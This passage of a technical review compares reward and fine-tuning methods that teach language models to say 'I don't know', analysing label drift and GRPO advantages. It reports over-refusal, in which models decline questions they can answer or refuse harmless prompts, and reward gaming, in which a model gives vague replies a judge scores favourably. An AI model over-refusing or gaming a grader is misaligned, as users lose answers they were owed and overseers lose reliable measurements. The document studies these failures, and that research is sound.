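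A larger model, Llama3.3-70B, judged whether each answer matched the reference. The main score, "truthfulness", is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Wei and colleagues call the percentage answered wrongly the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", but calculates it only from the questions a model did not answer correctly.

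The table gives right answers / wrong answers / truthfulness, averaged over the four test sets. R-Tuning is an older method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions labelled unknown.

| Method | Llama, no retrieval | Qwen, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval | Qwen, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 / 53.1 / −20.9 | 22.7 / 61.4 / −38.7 | 37.7 / 54.1 / −16.4 | 38.6 / 46.5 / −7.9 |
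| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / −13.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / −1.5 | 40.1 / 48.8 / −8.7 | 37.7 / 35.6 / 2.1 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / −26.7 | 28.6 / 70.6 / −42.0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 4.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 / −2.3 |
| Ternary reward | 31.0 / 20.5 / 10.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 5.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 25.6 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 23.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, TruthRL reduces hallucinations by 28.9% and improves truthfulness by 21.1% compared with the binary reward. Both figures are percentage-point changes for Llama with retrieval. Wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%, a relative drop of 61%, and truthfulness rose from 4.5 to 25.6. The conclusion puts "up to" before both figures, but they are the smallest gains among the four settings. For Qwen without retrieval, wrong answers fell by 57.7 points.

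The truthfulness measure favours the ternary reward because both use the same scoring, so the separate counts of right and wrong answers are more informative. For Llama with retrieval, right answers fell by 7.8 points and wrong answers fell by 28.9 points. This is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least 27% as much harm as a right answer does good.

The gains carried over only partly to MuSiQue, the hardest test set. With the ternary reward, both models had negative scores there in both setups, from −0.6 to −7.7, while a model that declined every question would have scored 0. Llama without retrieval got 8.2% of the questions right and 16.0% wrong, so it was right about a third of the time when it answered, well below the threshold it had trained on.

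Stronger models gained less from training. Training raised Llama3.3-70B's average truthfulness with retrieval from 22.1 to 29.9. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 36.8 on the same tests. It gave more right answers than the trained Llama, but also more wrong ones.

### Adding the labels

For the boundary-conditioned version, which the paper calls "knowledge-enhanced", Wei and colleagues labelled a training question unknown if none of 256 sampled replies was correct. On unknown questions, abstaining scored +1 and any other reply scored −1. Scores on the other questions did not change, so abstaining still scored 0 under the ternary reward and −1 under the binary reward.

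They tested all four combinations on Llama3.1-8B with retrieval. Each cell gives truthfulness, then the percentage of wrong answers.

| Test set | Binary | Binary with labels | Ternary | Ternary with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 20.8 / 39.5 | 27.4 / 30.6 | 37.2 / 19.4 | 32.7 / 21.9 |
| NaturalQuestions | 19.0 / 40.5 | 19.2 / 38.2 | 28.8 / 24.9 | 27.2 / 25.3 |
| HotpotQA | 25.9 / 37.0 | 28.9 / 32.0 | 37.4 / 14.9 | 35.1 / 13.4 |
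| MuSiQue | −47.6 / 73.7 | −28.9 / 52.3 | −0.9 / 15.9 | −2.3 / 15.0 |
| Average | 4.5 / 47.7 | 11.7 / 38.3 | 25.6 / 18.8 | 23.2 / 18.9 |

On every test set, the labels helped the binary reward but lowered the ternary reward's truthfulness, though the ternary reward's wrong answers became slightly rarer on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Adding truthfulness to the percentage of wrong answers gives the percentage of right ones, which fell from 44.4 to 42.1 on average when the ternary reward used labels. The labels required 256 extra replies per question and gave no overall benefit over the plain ternary reward.

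### Why the labels made so little difference

The formulas offer an explanation. What follows is a deduction from them, not an experimental result.

Take a question labelled unknown, and suppose the model's group of replies contains a abstentions, m wrong answers and no right ones. A wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores c. Once GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, the advantages are

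+√(m/a) for an abstention and −√(a/m) for a wrong answer,

for any c above −1. The value of c has dropped out. When a group contains only two different scores, widening the gap between them increases each reply's distance from the average and the standard deviation in the same proportion, and the division cancels the change. The table shows this for a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions.

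| Reward | Score for abstaining | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary with labels | +1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Ternary | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Ternary with labels | +1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Most groups for unknown questions should look like this, because the model had already failed each question 256 times. In these groups, adding labels to the ternary reward has no effect, but adding them to the binary reward trains the model to abstain, where before it learned nothing.

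The binary reward with labels still falls well short of the ternary one because it scores questions not labelled unknown as before. Even a question that the model gets right only 5% of the time will almost always be labelled known, so abstaining on it scores the same as a wrong answer. Consistent with this, the labels raised the average abstention rate under the binary reward from 0.1% to 11.7%, compared with 36.8% for the ternary reward without labels.

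Labels can make the ternary reward worse when a right answer turns up on an "unknown" question, because the labelled reward gives −1 to every reply except an abstention. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the right answer's advantage drops from +2.12 to −0.58, so GRPO discourages it. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly could miss 256 times in a row and have the question labelled "unknown", yet about 8% of its groups of eight would contain a right answer. Training may raise the model's chance of being right further.

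Wei and colleagues attribute the drop of 2.4 points in truthfulness to the fixed labels, which are not updated as the model changes. This is compatible with the deduction, which also implies that an outdated "unknown" label has no effect until the model starts producing right answers, and then penalises them. The drop is also small enough to be a difference between training runs.

The cancellation depends on dividing by the standard deviation. In a GRPO variant that only subtracts the average, raising the score for abstaining from 0 to +1 would double both advantages in the example, from +0.75 and −0.25 to +1.5 and −0.5. The labels would then make the model learn faster from unknown questions.

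The score for abstaining also cancels in groups that contain only right answers and abstentions. With the division, its exact size matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Those groups come mainly from questions the model sometimes gets right, and TruthRL's labelled reward leaves the score for abstaining at 0 on nearly all of these questions. To change behaviour there, a boundary-conditioned reward would need different scores for partly known questions.

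Wei and colleagues also used the labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The better reply was "I don't know" for unknown questions and a right answer for the others, and the worse reply was always a wrong answer. Llama's average truthfulness with retrieval was −10.1 after one round. Three further rounds, each using new pairs built from the updated model, raised it to 12.6, but it fell to −2.0 after a fourth. GRPO with no labels reached 25.6. DPO and GRPO differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the labels, but the labels clearly weren't enough to make up for the disadvantage of training on prepared pairs.

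### Does the model abstain where it lacks knowledge?

Wei and colleagues argue that TruthRL does more than make a model abstain more often on everything, which would also reduce its wrong answers. Their main evidence comes from difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. With retrieval, the Llama model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5% of these questions and answered the other 15.5% wrongly, while the model trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

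The 84.5% abstention rate on difficult questions should be compared with the rate on all questions the model did not get right, because any model that abstains will do so more often among those than overall. Across CRAG, the ternary model got 56.6% right, 19.4% wrong and abstained on 24.0%, so it abstained on 55% of the questions it did not get right. Its rate on the difficult questions is well above that, so it did distinguish them from its other failures. Its wrong answers were more concentrated among questions that other methods could sometimes answer.

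These difficult questions can't reveal over-refusal, since there were almost no right answers to lose, but the accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. The model trained with the binary reward almost never abstains, so its accuracy is roughly what the ternary model would have scored by always answering. Across the four settings in the first table, the right answers lost amount to 12% to 22% of the ternary model's abstentions. If it had abstained at random, the figure would have been 29% to 52%, the binary model's accuracy on all questions. The ternary model clearly abstained selectively, and most of its abstentions look justified. This assumes that both rewards left the models with the same knowledge, which may not be quite true.

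Comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, provide weaker evidence. TruthRL raised truthfulness on these from 9.7 to 52.4, but abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of the improvement came from right answers, which rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, so the result is useful but has little to do with recognising a knowledge boundary.

The results on the difficult questions and the comparison questions both come from the setup with retrieval, where a model may abstain because the documents are unhelpful. They therefore describe the knowledge boundary of the model and its documents together. The setup without retrieval tests parametric knowledge more directly, and the estimated loss from abstaining there is at the lower end of the range, at 12% for Llama and 15% for Qwen.

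### The grader can move the threshold

The ternary reward only works if the grader marks correct answers as correct. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a program that matched text, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got practically none right. Reference answers in CRAG can be whole sentences, such as one stating that the singer Lizzo has never won the Grammy for Album of the Year, though she has had two nominations. The correct answer "0" doesn't match that sentence, so the program marks it wrong.

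Suppose a grader accepts a share s of the right answers and rejects all the wrong ones. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if ps > 1/2, or p > 1/(2s). If the grader accepts 70% of right answers, the threshold for p rises from 50% to 71%. If it accepts fewer than half, abstaining has the higher expected reward even when the model is certain to be right.

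The choice of judge model mattered much less. TruthRL scored 37.2 on CRAG with the original judge, 35.6 when Qwen2.5-72B regraded the results, and 39.7 when Gemma3-27B did. It stayed ahead of the other methods under both new judges.

### How much should abstaining earn?

TruthRL's main reward fixes the score for abstaining at 0. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied that score in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used GRPO to train two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. They added "I don't know" to the four options for each question.

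If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores c, a model with probability p of being right should answer when 2p − 1 > c, which means when p > (1 + c)/2. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

| Score for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
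| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

As expected, neither model abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and also earns −0.5 on average, so abstaining can never do better on average than guessing, however little the model knows.

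The same score for abstaining affected the two models very differently. At 0.3, Qwen still answered 58% of the questions and was right on 82% of those, while Granite stopped answering altogether. Always abstaining earns 0.3 per question, only slightly less than the 0.32 or so that Granite would have earned with the behaviour it had learned at a score of 0. A score that suits a strong model can make a weak one abstain on every question, so a trainer needs some idea of how often the model is right before choosing the score.

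Jha and colleagues recommend moderate scores for abstaining, from about −0.25 to 0.3, but their own results show no sign of improvement for Qwen. Before training, when Qwen could abstain, its right answers exceeded its wrong ones by 38.1 points. After training with a score of 0, which rewards exactly this difference, the gap was 28.7 points. With only about 100 test questions, this drop could be chance. The jump in Granite's abstentions from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

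On MATH, a set of hard problems with open answers, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems before training and on none after GRPO with a score of −0.25. GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model produces, so it had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples of abstaining. In one version, they used "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the questions, and in another, to every question the model had got wrong. After GRPO with a score of −0.5, the model trained on random examples got 35% right and 26% wrong. The model trained on examples based on its own errors did worse, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong.

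This does not show that random labels are better than informed ones, because the two models started GRPO with different habits. The model trained on its own errors was already abstaining about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the model trained on random labels, and Jha and colleagues think it could not recover. With a score of 0 for abstaining, it ended up declining 96% of the problems. Granite trained without examples of abstaining had answered 66% correctly, so answering every problem would have earned far more reward.

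### BARREL: labels in the examples, not in the reward

In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) also taught models to abstain before reinforcement learning, but they used examples of reasoning. They labelled a question known if at least one sampled answer was right, and unknown otherwise. GPT-4 then wrote the examples. For a known question, it considered several candidate answers and settled on the right one. For an unknown question, they told it to pretend not to know, reject each candidate for lack of evidence and finally decline to answer.

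The labels shaped these examples and the mix of questions for GRPO, which had two known questions for each unknown one. Regardless of label, the reward was +1 for a right answer, −0.5 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. BARREL's reward is therefore an ordinary ternary reward with an answer threshold of 25%, although the name stands for "boundary-aware reasoning".

A score of −0.5 for abstaining eliminated abstention in the MedMCQA experiment but not in BARREL. BARREL's questions are open-ended, so a blind guess is almost always wrong and earns close to −1 on average. Abstaining therefore still scores better when the model can only guess blindly.

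The table compares BARREL with a version of GRPO that rewards only right answers. It gives the percentages of right answers / wrong answers / abstentions, averaged over three sets of factual questions answered without retrieval.

| Model | GRPO rewarding only right answers | BARREL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 / 52.5 / 0.3 | 40.7 / 29.6 / 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.7 / 71.3 / 0.0 | 28.3 / 25.5 / 46.2 |
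| Qwen3-8B | 50.6 / 49.2 / 0.2 | 50.5 / 19.6 / 29.9 |

The two Qwen models lost almost no right answers. On the Llama model, Yang and colleagues also tried filtering the answers after ordinary GRPO, using a probe of the model's hidden states. The filter removed 6.9 points of right answers and 11.2 points of wrong ones. BARREL removed about twice as many wrong answers (22.9 points) with a similar loss of right ones (6.5 points). The probe was poor, with an AUC of 0.53, so this is a weak test of probing in general.

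BARREL needed both of its stages. When Yang and colleagues gave the Llama model the worked examples but scored abstaining the same as a wrong answer, it abstained on about 1% of questions. When they skipped the examples and used the reward with −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 3%. With both the examples and that reward, it abstained on 29.7%.

TruthRL worked without the examples, probably because its models already abstained sometimes. With retrieval and TruthRL's prompt, Llama3.1-8B abstained on about 8% of questions before training. If that rate were the same for every question, about half of all groups of eight replies would contain an abstention for GRPO to reinforce. BARREL's Llama model started at 0.2%, so fewer than 2% of groups would contain an abstention under the same assumption.

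The labels still cause problems in BARREL, because one lucky answer is enough for a question to be labelled known. The fine-tuning examples then show the model reasoning confidently to an answer it may rarely produce by itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some examples have wrong labels and expect GRPO to correct some of the resulting errors. The Llama model's accuracy was 31.9% after fine-tuning on the examples alone, and GRPO raised it to 40.7%. In one case, the model declined to name the composer of the opera *Turandot* after fine-tuning but correctly answered Puccini after GRPO.

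Yang and colleagues repeated the Llama training with five random seeds. The standard deviation was 1.8 points for right answers and 4.1 points for wrong ones. With the ternary reward, TruthRL's labels lowered right answers by 2.3 points and raised wrong ones by 0.1. If TruthRL's runs vary as much as Yang's, these changes are too small to distinguish from no effect.

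## Refusal training whose labels went out of date

In TruthRL, an outdated label has no effect until the model starts producing correct answers. Labels have much more influence in supervised fine-tuning, where the trainer writes a target reply for each question and training makes the words of that reply more probable. If the target is "I don't know", every pass through the data pushes the model towards abstaining, even if it has since become able to answer correctly.

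### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this kind of training in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model each training question once, then labelled the question certain if the answer matched the reference and uncertain if it didn't.

The main R-Tuning method kept the right answer for every question and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. A variant called R-Tuning-R replaced the answers to uncertain questions with "I don't know", and later papers often describe R-Tuning as if it were this variant. Zhang and colleagues preferred the main method because replacement throws away right answers that the model could learn from.

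The variant's results hint at a problem with the labels. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B got 37.8% of one set of ParaRel questions right. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers to similar questions raised this to 63.7%. R-Tuning-R answered only 44.1% of the questions and got 86% of those right, which is 37.9% of the whole set. That is about the same share as the model got right before fine-tuning, and the labels were based on what it could answer then. Outdated labels may not explain the whole gap, because R-Tuning-R also saw fewer right answers during training.

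On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the same model answered only 9.6% of questions after R-Tuning-R. Its accuracy before the training was 26.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its "certain" labels probably came from lucky guesses.

### Two explanations for over-refusal

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) try to explain why models trained this way refuse to answer so often. They cite a fall in accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They propose two causes and a method, CRaFT, to address both.

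The first cause, static conflict, arises when similar questions have opposite targets. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's hidden states for questions with the target "I don't know" and questions that kept their answers as targets. They counted a conflict if a refusal question had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to any answered question. Conflicts were common when the labels depended only on whether the model answered correctly.

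Zhu and colleagues argue that a tiny change in the hidden state can make the probability of the right answer jump. A simpler explanation seems more likely, because this probability is a smooth function of the hidden state. The hidden state determines which answer the model prefers and how strongly, but not whether that answer is true. Two questions can produce nearly the same state and the same preference for option B even though B is right for only one of them.

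CRaFT reduces these conflicts by also selecting questions by certainty. It keeps the answers the model is most sure of and uses the questions the model is least sure of as refusal examples. A drawback is that the refusal examples tend to omit mistakes the model makes confidently, though these would be hard to learn from anyway. Refusal training on associated errors gives poor results, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to hidden states too varied to support one pattern of refusal.

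The second cause, dynamic conflict, is a form of boundary drift. Fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, but the targets still reflect what it could answer before.

When asked where the French architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, R-Tuning-R replied that it was impossible to know, although the answer is Paris. The percentages in this table are invented to show how an outdated label could produce such a reply.

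| Stage | Chance of "Paris" when the model answers | Chance of abstaining | Share of all replies that are "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| After one pass | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| After three passes | 60% | 90% | 6% |

If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, the "unknown" label is correct at the start. Other training examples then make the model better at recalling facts of this kind. By the third pass, its chance of being right is above 50%, but the training target is still "I don't know" and the model declines nine times in ten.

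### How CRaFT predicts which labels will expire

CRaFT tries to find such questions before refusal training begins, by running a short trial on a copy of the model:

1. Ask the original model every training question and record its correctness, μ, and certainty, σ. For multiple-choice questions, μ is the probability of the right option and σ is the negative entropy of the four options, Σ p log p. For open questions, sample ten answers. Then μ is the share that are right and σ is the average similarity in meaning between pairs of answers.
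2. Fine-tune a copy on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers almost perfectly. Zhu and colleagues call this rehearsal training, and it should add almost no new facts.
3. Ask the copy all the questions again and calculate Δμ, its correctness minus the original model's.
4. Choose a cut-off for μ. Questions at or above it can keep their answers. Questions below it can become refusals if μ fell, and are discarded if μ rose.
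5. Keep the answers to the most certain questions in the first group. Replace the answers to the least certain questions in the second group with "I don't know".
6. Fine-tune the original model on this selection. Zhu and colleagues aimed for four refusals to each kept answer.

Suppose the original model correctly answers "Paris" in three of ten tries and the rehearsed copy does so in four. Then Δμ is +0.1, and CRaFT discards the question. But if the copy's true chance of answering "Paris" is 40%, it will give fewer than three right answers in ten tries about 17% of the time, and the question will then remain a candidate for refusal.

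The printed algorithm also discards questions whose μ does not change. Taken literally, this discards every question the model never gets right, since a μ of 0 cannot fall. The version in a caption in the same paper discards only questions whose μ rose, which makes more sense.

### How much the boundary moved

Zhu and colleagues measured these shifts in Llama-3-8B, using 1,000 rehearsal questions.

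| Measurement | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions measured | 14,042 | 87,622 |
| Questions with μ below 0.5 at first | 5,175 | 42,457 |
| Of these, questions whose μ rose | 3,571 (69%) | 5,034 (12%) |

A question's μ can rise without the question becoming known. A move from 5% to 8% counts as a rise, and the table does not show how many questions crossed 50%. On MMLU, μ rose for only 13% of the questions that started at 50% or above. Low scores would also rise, and few high ones would, if fine-tuning simply made the model's probabilities less extreme.

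On TriviaQA, sampling noise could explain much of the 12%. If a model has a constant 5% chance of answering a question correctly, a second set of ten answers will contain more correct ones than the first about 27% of the time. The share of questions that improved stayed at 12% when Zhu and colleagues used 200, 1,000 or 3,000 rehearsal questions. It rose to 23% with 8,000, an increase that is harder to attribute to noise.

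These measurements come from a copy of the model trained to give answers it already knew. Zhu and colleagues infer that similar shifts happen during refusal training, where most targets are "I don't know", and that these shifts cause over-refusal. A direct test would stop refusal training partway, require the model to answer, and count how many "unknown" questions it now gets right. KARL, a reinforcement-learning method, needs no forecast because it re-estimates the boundary at every training step.

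### CRaFT reduced errors more than over-refusal

The table shows percentages of right / wrong answers for Llama-3-8B. The remaining replies are nearly all abstentions. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Test set | Prompt allowing refusal | Labels from correctness only | Correctness and rehearsal | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.0 / 17.0 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 62.1 / 18.4 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
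| ARC-Challenge | 65.3 / 14.4 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 78.2 / 17.3 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| TriviaQA | 53.9 / 20.8 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.0 / 11.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| NaturalQuestions | 31.1 / 38.6 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 15.8 / 23.5 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

If outdated labels caused much of the over-refusal, discarding the affected questions should have restored some right answers. Instead, the rehearsal filter lowered the share of right answers on all four test sets, and did the same for Llama-2-7B. One possible reason is that the planned mix still had four refusals for each answer, so a discarded question could simply make room for another refusal. (The mix for MMLU is unclear. It called for 4,000 refusals, but with a cut-off of 0.5 at most 1,604 questions would have qualified.)

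Selecting by certainty without rehearsal restored right answers on the two open-ended test sets, by 4 to 5 points for both models, but it also added wrong answers, by 2 to 16 points. The full method gave fewer right answers than correctness-only labels in seven of eight comparisons, so its gains come mainly from fewer wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues report those gains using a measure they call the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They define it geometrically, but it simplifies to

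right answers − L × wrong answers,

where L is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. This is the ternary scoring rule again, with an answer threshold equal to the original model's accuracy. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, L is about 2, and CRaFT scores 34.0 compared with 20.4 for correctness-only labels. With L = 1, the scores would be 43.7 and 42.3. On TriviaQA with L = 1, both methods score slightly below the untrained model with a prompt that allows refusal. CRaFT's advantage for Llama-2-7B holds up better, at 1 to 5 points across the four test sets with L = 1.

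### Training only on what the model knows

Trainers can also use labels to decide which facts to leave out. In earlier experiments, Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know makes it hallucinate more. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore removed such facts from the training replies, an approach they call knowledge-aligned fine-tuning.

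The training data came from about 3,500 conversations in OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection. The language model GPT-5-mini split the replies into 64,301 claims, of which 39,853 depended on knowledge. GPT-5-mini wrote five questions about each knowledge-dependent claim, and the untuned Qwen3-4B answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions received a supporting answer and no more than two received a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the replies without the 8,199 unknown claims, and 302 replies became refusals because too little remained.

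Becker and colleagues asked the resulting model for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56% of its claims, compared with 36% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. However, it refused 252 times rather than 4, and made half as many supported claims. Its combined factuality score in the paper was 76 rather than 34, but that score counts every refusal as fully supported.

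A controlled test shows that the content of the other training replies can matter more than the examples of refusal. Becker and colleagues kept the training data at 302 refusals and 1,777 other replies, but varied which knowledge-dependent claims the other replies contained. The model refused 214 biography requests when it knew all those claims, 13 when it knew half, and 4 when it knew none. Training a model to state facts it does not know therefore seems to cancel most of the effect of the refusal examples. The replies with only unknown claims were also shorter, which may account for some of the difference.

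This method did not solve over-refusal either. Judging by the precision and recall figures from three tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, the model declined 23% to 47% of the answerable ones, about twice as many as after ordinary fine-tuning. It also declined 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

Some labels were wrong from the start. The pipeline removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, although nine of ten answers gave the right year. Three answers named the wrong city, and with the questions combined, the pipeline counted those errors as evidence against the whole claim.

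Becker and colleagues labelled the claims once and then trained for five passes, without measuring whether the labels still held. Training only on known facts does not necessarily keep the model's knowledge boundary fixed, since correctness on MMLU shifted even in CRaFT's rehearsal training, which used only such facts. Labelling this small dataset cost about $44, so rechecking the labels during training would be affordable. A large dataset would need a cheaper method.

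### Retrieved text also moves the boundary

A label can stop being accurate even if the model's weights don't change. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave models factual questions with retrieved passages. They first labelled what each model knew without the passages, using 16 sampled answers and one at temperature 0. They measured over-refusal as the share of questions the model refused among those it should have been able to answer.

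| Qwen2.5-7B | No passages | Ten irrelevant passages | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Refusal training without passages | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Refusal training with irrelevant passages | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

The refusal training without passages followed R-Tuning but used "I don't know" as the target for unknown questions. It nearly doubled over-refusal when all the passages were irrelevant. When the training included irrelevant passages, the model still had to give the right answer if it knew it without help, and decline otherwise. This training brought over-refusal in the same setting below its original level.

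Some of these over-refusals are not errors of self-knowledge. Before refusal training, irrelevant passages reduced the model's accuracy from 41% to 17%, and a model that is less likely to be right has more reason to abstain. These refusals are still a failure of the whole system, which could have answered more questions by ignoring the passages.

Useful passages create the opposite problem. With a useful passage present, the original model answered 86% of all questions correctly, including many it could not answer alone. Zhou and colleagues kept their original labels, so a refusal on one of those questions counted as proper even though a passage contained the answer. The over-refusal figures in the last column are therefore probably too low. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading too much into the refusal scores in this setting.

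Checking the model again when it answers can help. Zhou and colleagues compared its uncertainty with and without the passages, then used the result to choose between answering from memory, answering with the passages and abstaining. For the model trained with irrelevant passages, this reduced over-refusal to 18%, from 46% with a single cut-off on uncertainty. Some search agents similarly refit their estimates as training changes the model.

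Zhou and colleagues measured how supplying passages changes a model's answers and refusals. Their measurements are direct evidence that the knowledge boundary depends on the text supplied, but they did not track how the boundary changes during refusal training.

### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals affect each other

Models also learn to refuse harmful requests, often in a separate stage of training. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, examined whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one unanswerable, one unsafe, and an acceptable version of each.

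In six models, the average change in hidden state between an acceptable prompt and its refused counterpart pointed in a similar direction for safety refusals and knowledge refusals. The cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two directions were most similar. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

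The unanswerable prompts were mostly about fictional or nonexistent things. Recognising an invented name differs from failing to recall a real fact, so the shared direction may be weaker for ordinary gaps in knowledge.

Son and colleagues also trained three models with CRaFT and tested them on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The refusal rate rose from 26% to 60% for Llama-3-8B and from 35% to 55% for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 83% to 69% for Gemma-2-9B. Training a model to admit ignorance can therefore make it refuse requests that have nothing to do with missing knowledge, though the effect depends on the model.

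The order of training mattered a lot. The safety training aimed to make models refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. The table gives the percentages of right / wrong answers on TriviaQA, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1 / 19.8; 26.4 | 68.2 / 19.6; 82.8 |
| Knowledge refusal only | 51.6 / 8.7; 59.6 | 53.3 / 9.2; 68.6 |
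| Knowledge refusal, then safety | 57.5 / 12.0; 15.2 | 67.5 / 8.8; 32.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge refusal | 42.2 / 8.3; 74.8 | 43.6 / 11.5; 84.2 |

Son and colleagues measured how the models' behaviour changed between training stages but did not separately test what the models could recall. Still, their results suggest that CRaFT had made both models decline questions they could answer. After subsequent safety training, Gemma regained 14 points in correct answers with no increase in wrong ones. Llama gained 5.9 points in correct answers and 3.3 in wrong ones, so about 64% of its extra answers were correct.

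## KARL: estimating the boundary again at every training step

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces CRaFT's forecast with labels that only need to be accurate for one training step. GRPO already samples a group of replies to each question, so KARL checks whether any of them is right and uses the result to set that group's rewards. This online estimate needs no extra sampling, whereas TruthRL's labels required 256 additional replies per question.

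### One right reply changes the reward

The result of that check decides what each reply earns.

| Reply | At least one reply is right | No reply is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | cannot occur |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a group of eight replies contains one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The right answer scores +1 and the other seven replies score −1, so the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66. The right answer's advantage is 1.75/0.66, or +2.65, and each of the other replies gets −0.25/0.66, or −0.38. GRPO therefore discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong answers.

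If a sixth wrong answer replaces the right one, the abstentions score +1 and the wrong answers −1, as under TruthRL's labels, and each abstention has an advantage of +1.73. The next table compares these figures with those for a ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1.

| Group of eight | Reply | KARL | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstaining | Right | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| | Wrong | −0.38 | −0.71 |
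| | "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | Wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | "I don't know" | +1.73 | +1.73 |

The second group gets the same advantages from both rewards because of the cancellation that made TruthRL's labels ineffective. KARL's reward therefore acts like a binary reward when a group contains a right answer and like a ternary reward when it doesn't. KARL's reward and the ternary reward give different advantages only in groups that contain all three kinds of reply.

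KARL also avoids a fault in TruthRL's labelled reward, which could penalise a right answer to a question labelled "unknown". In KARL, a right answer changes the question's label.

### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, without retrieval or written reasoning. They first used a program to identify abstentions by phrases such as "I don't know", then had Llama3.3-70B judge the remaining replies. They separated the two steps because the models had learned to give vague replies when Llama3.3-70B also identified abstentions. A reply that mentioned a possible answer but expressed doubt could be counted as correct if the answer was right and as an abstention if it was wrong.

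Under the ternary reward, Llama's abstentions rose quickly in the first steps of training, while its correct answers became rarer. The effect was worst in the run that used only 64 questions per update, where the model soon abstained on every question. Every reply then earned the same reward, so the rewards could no longer change the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

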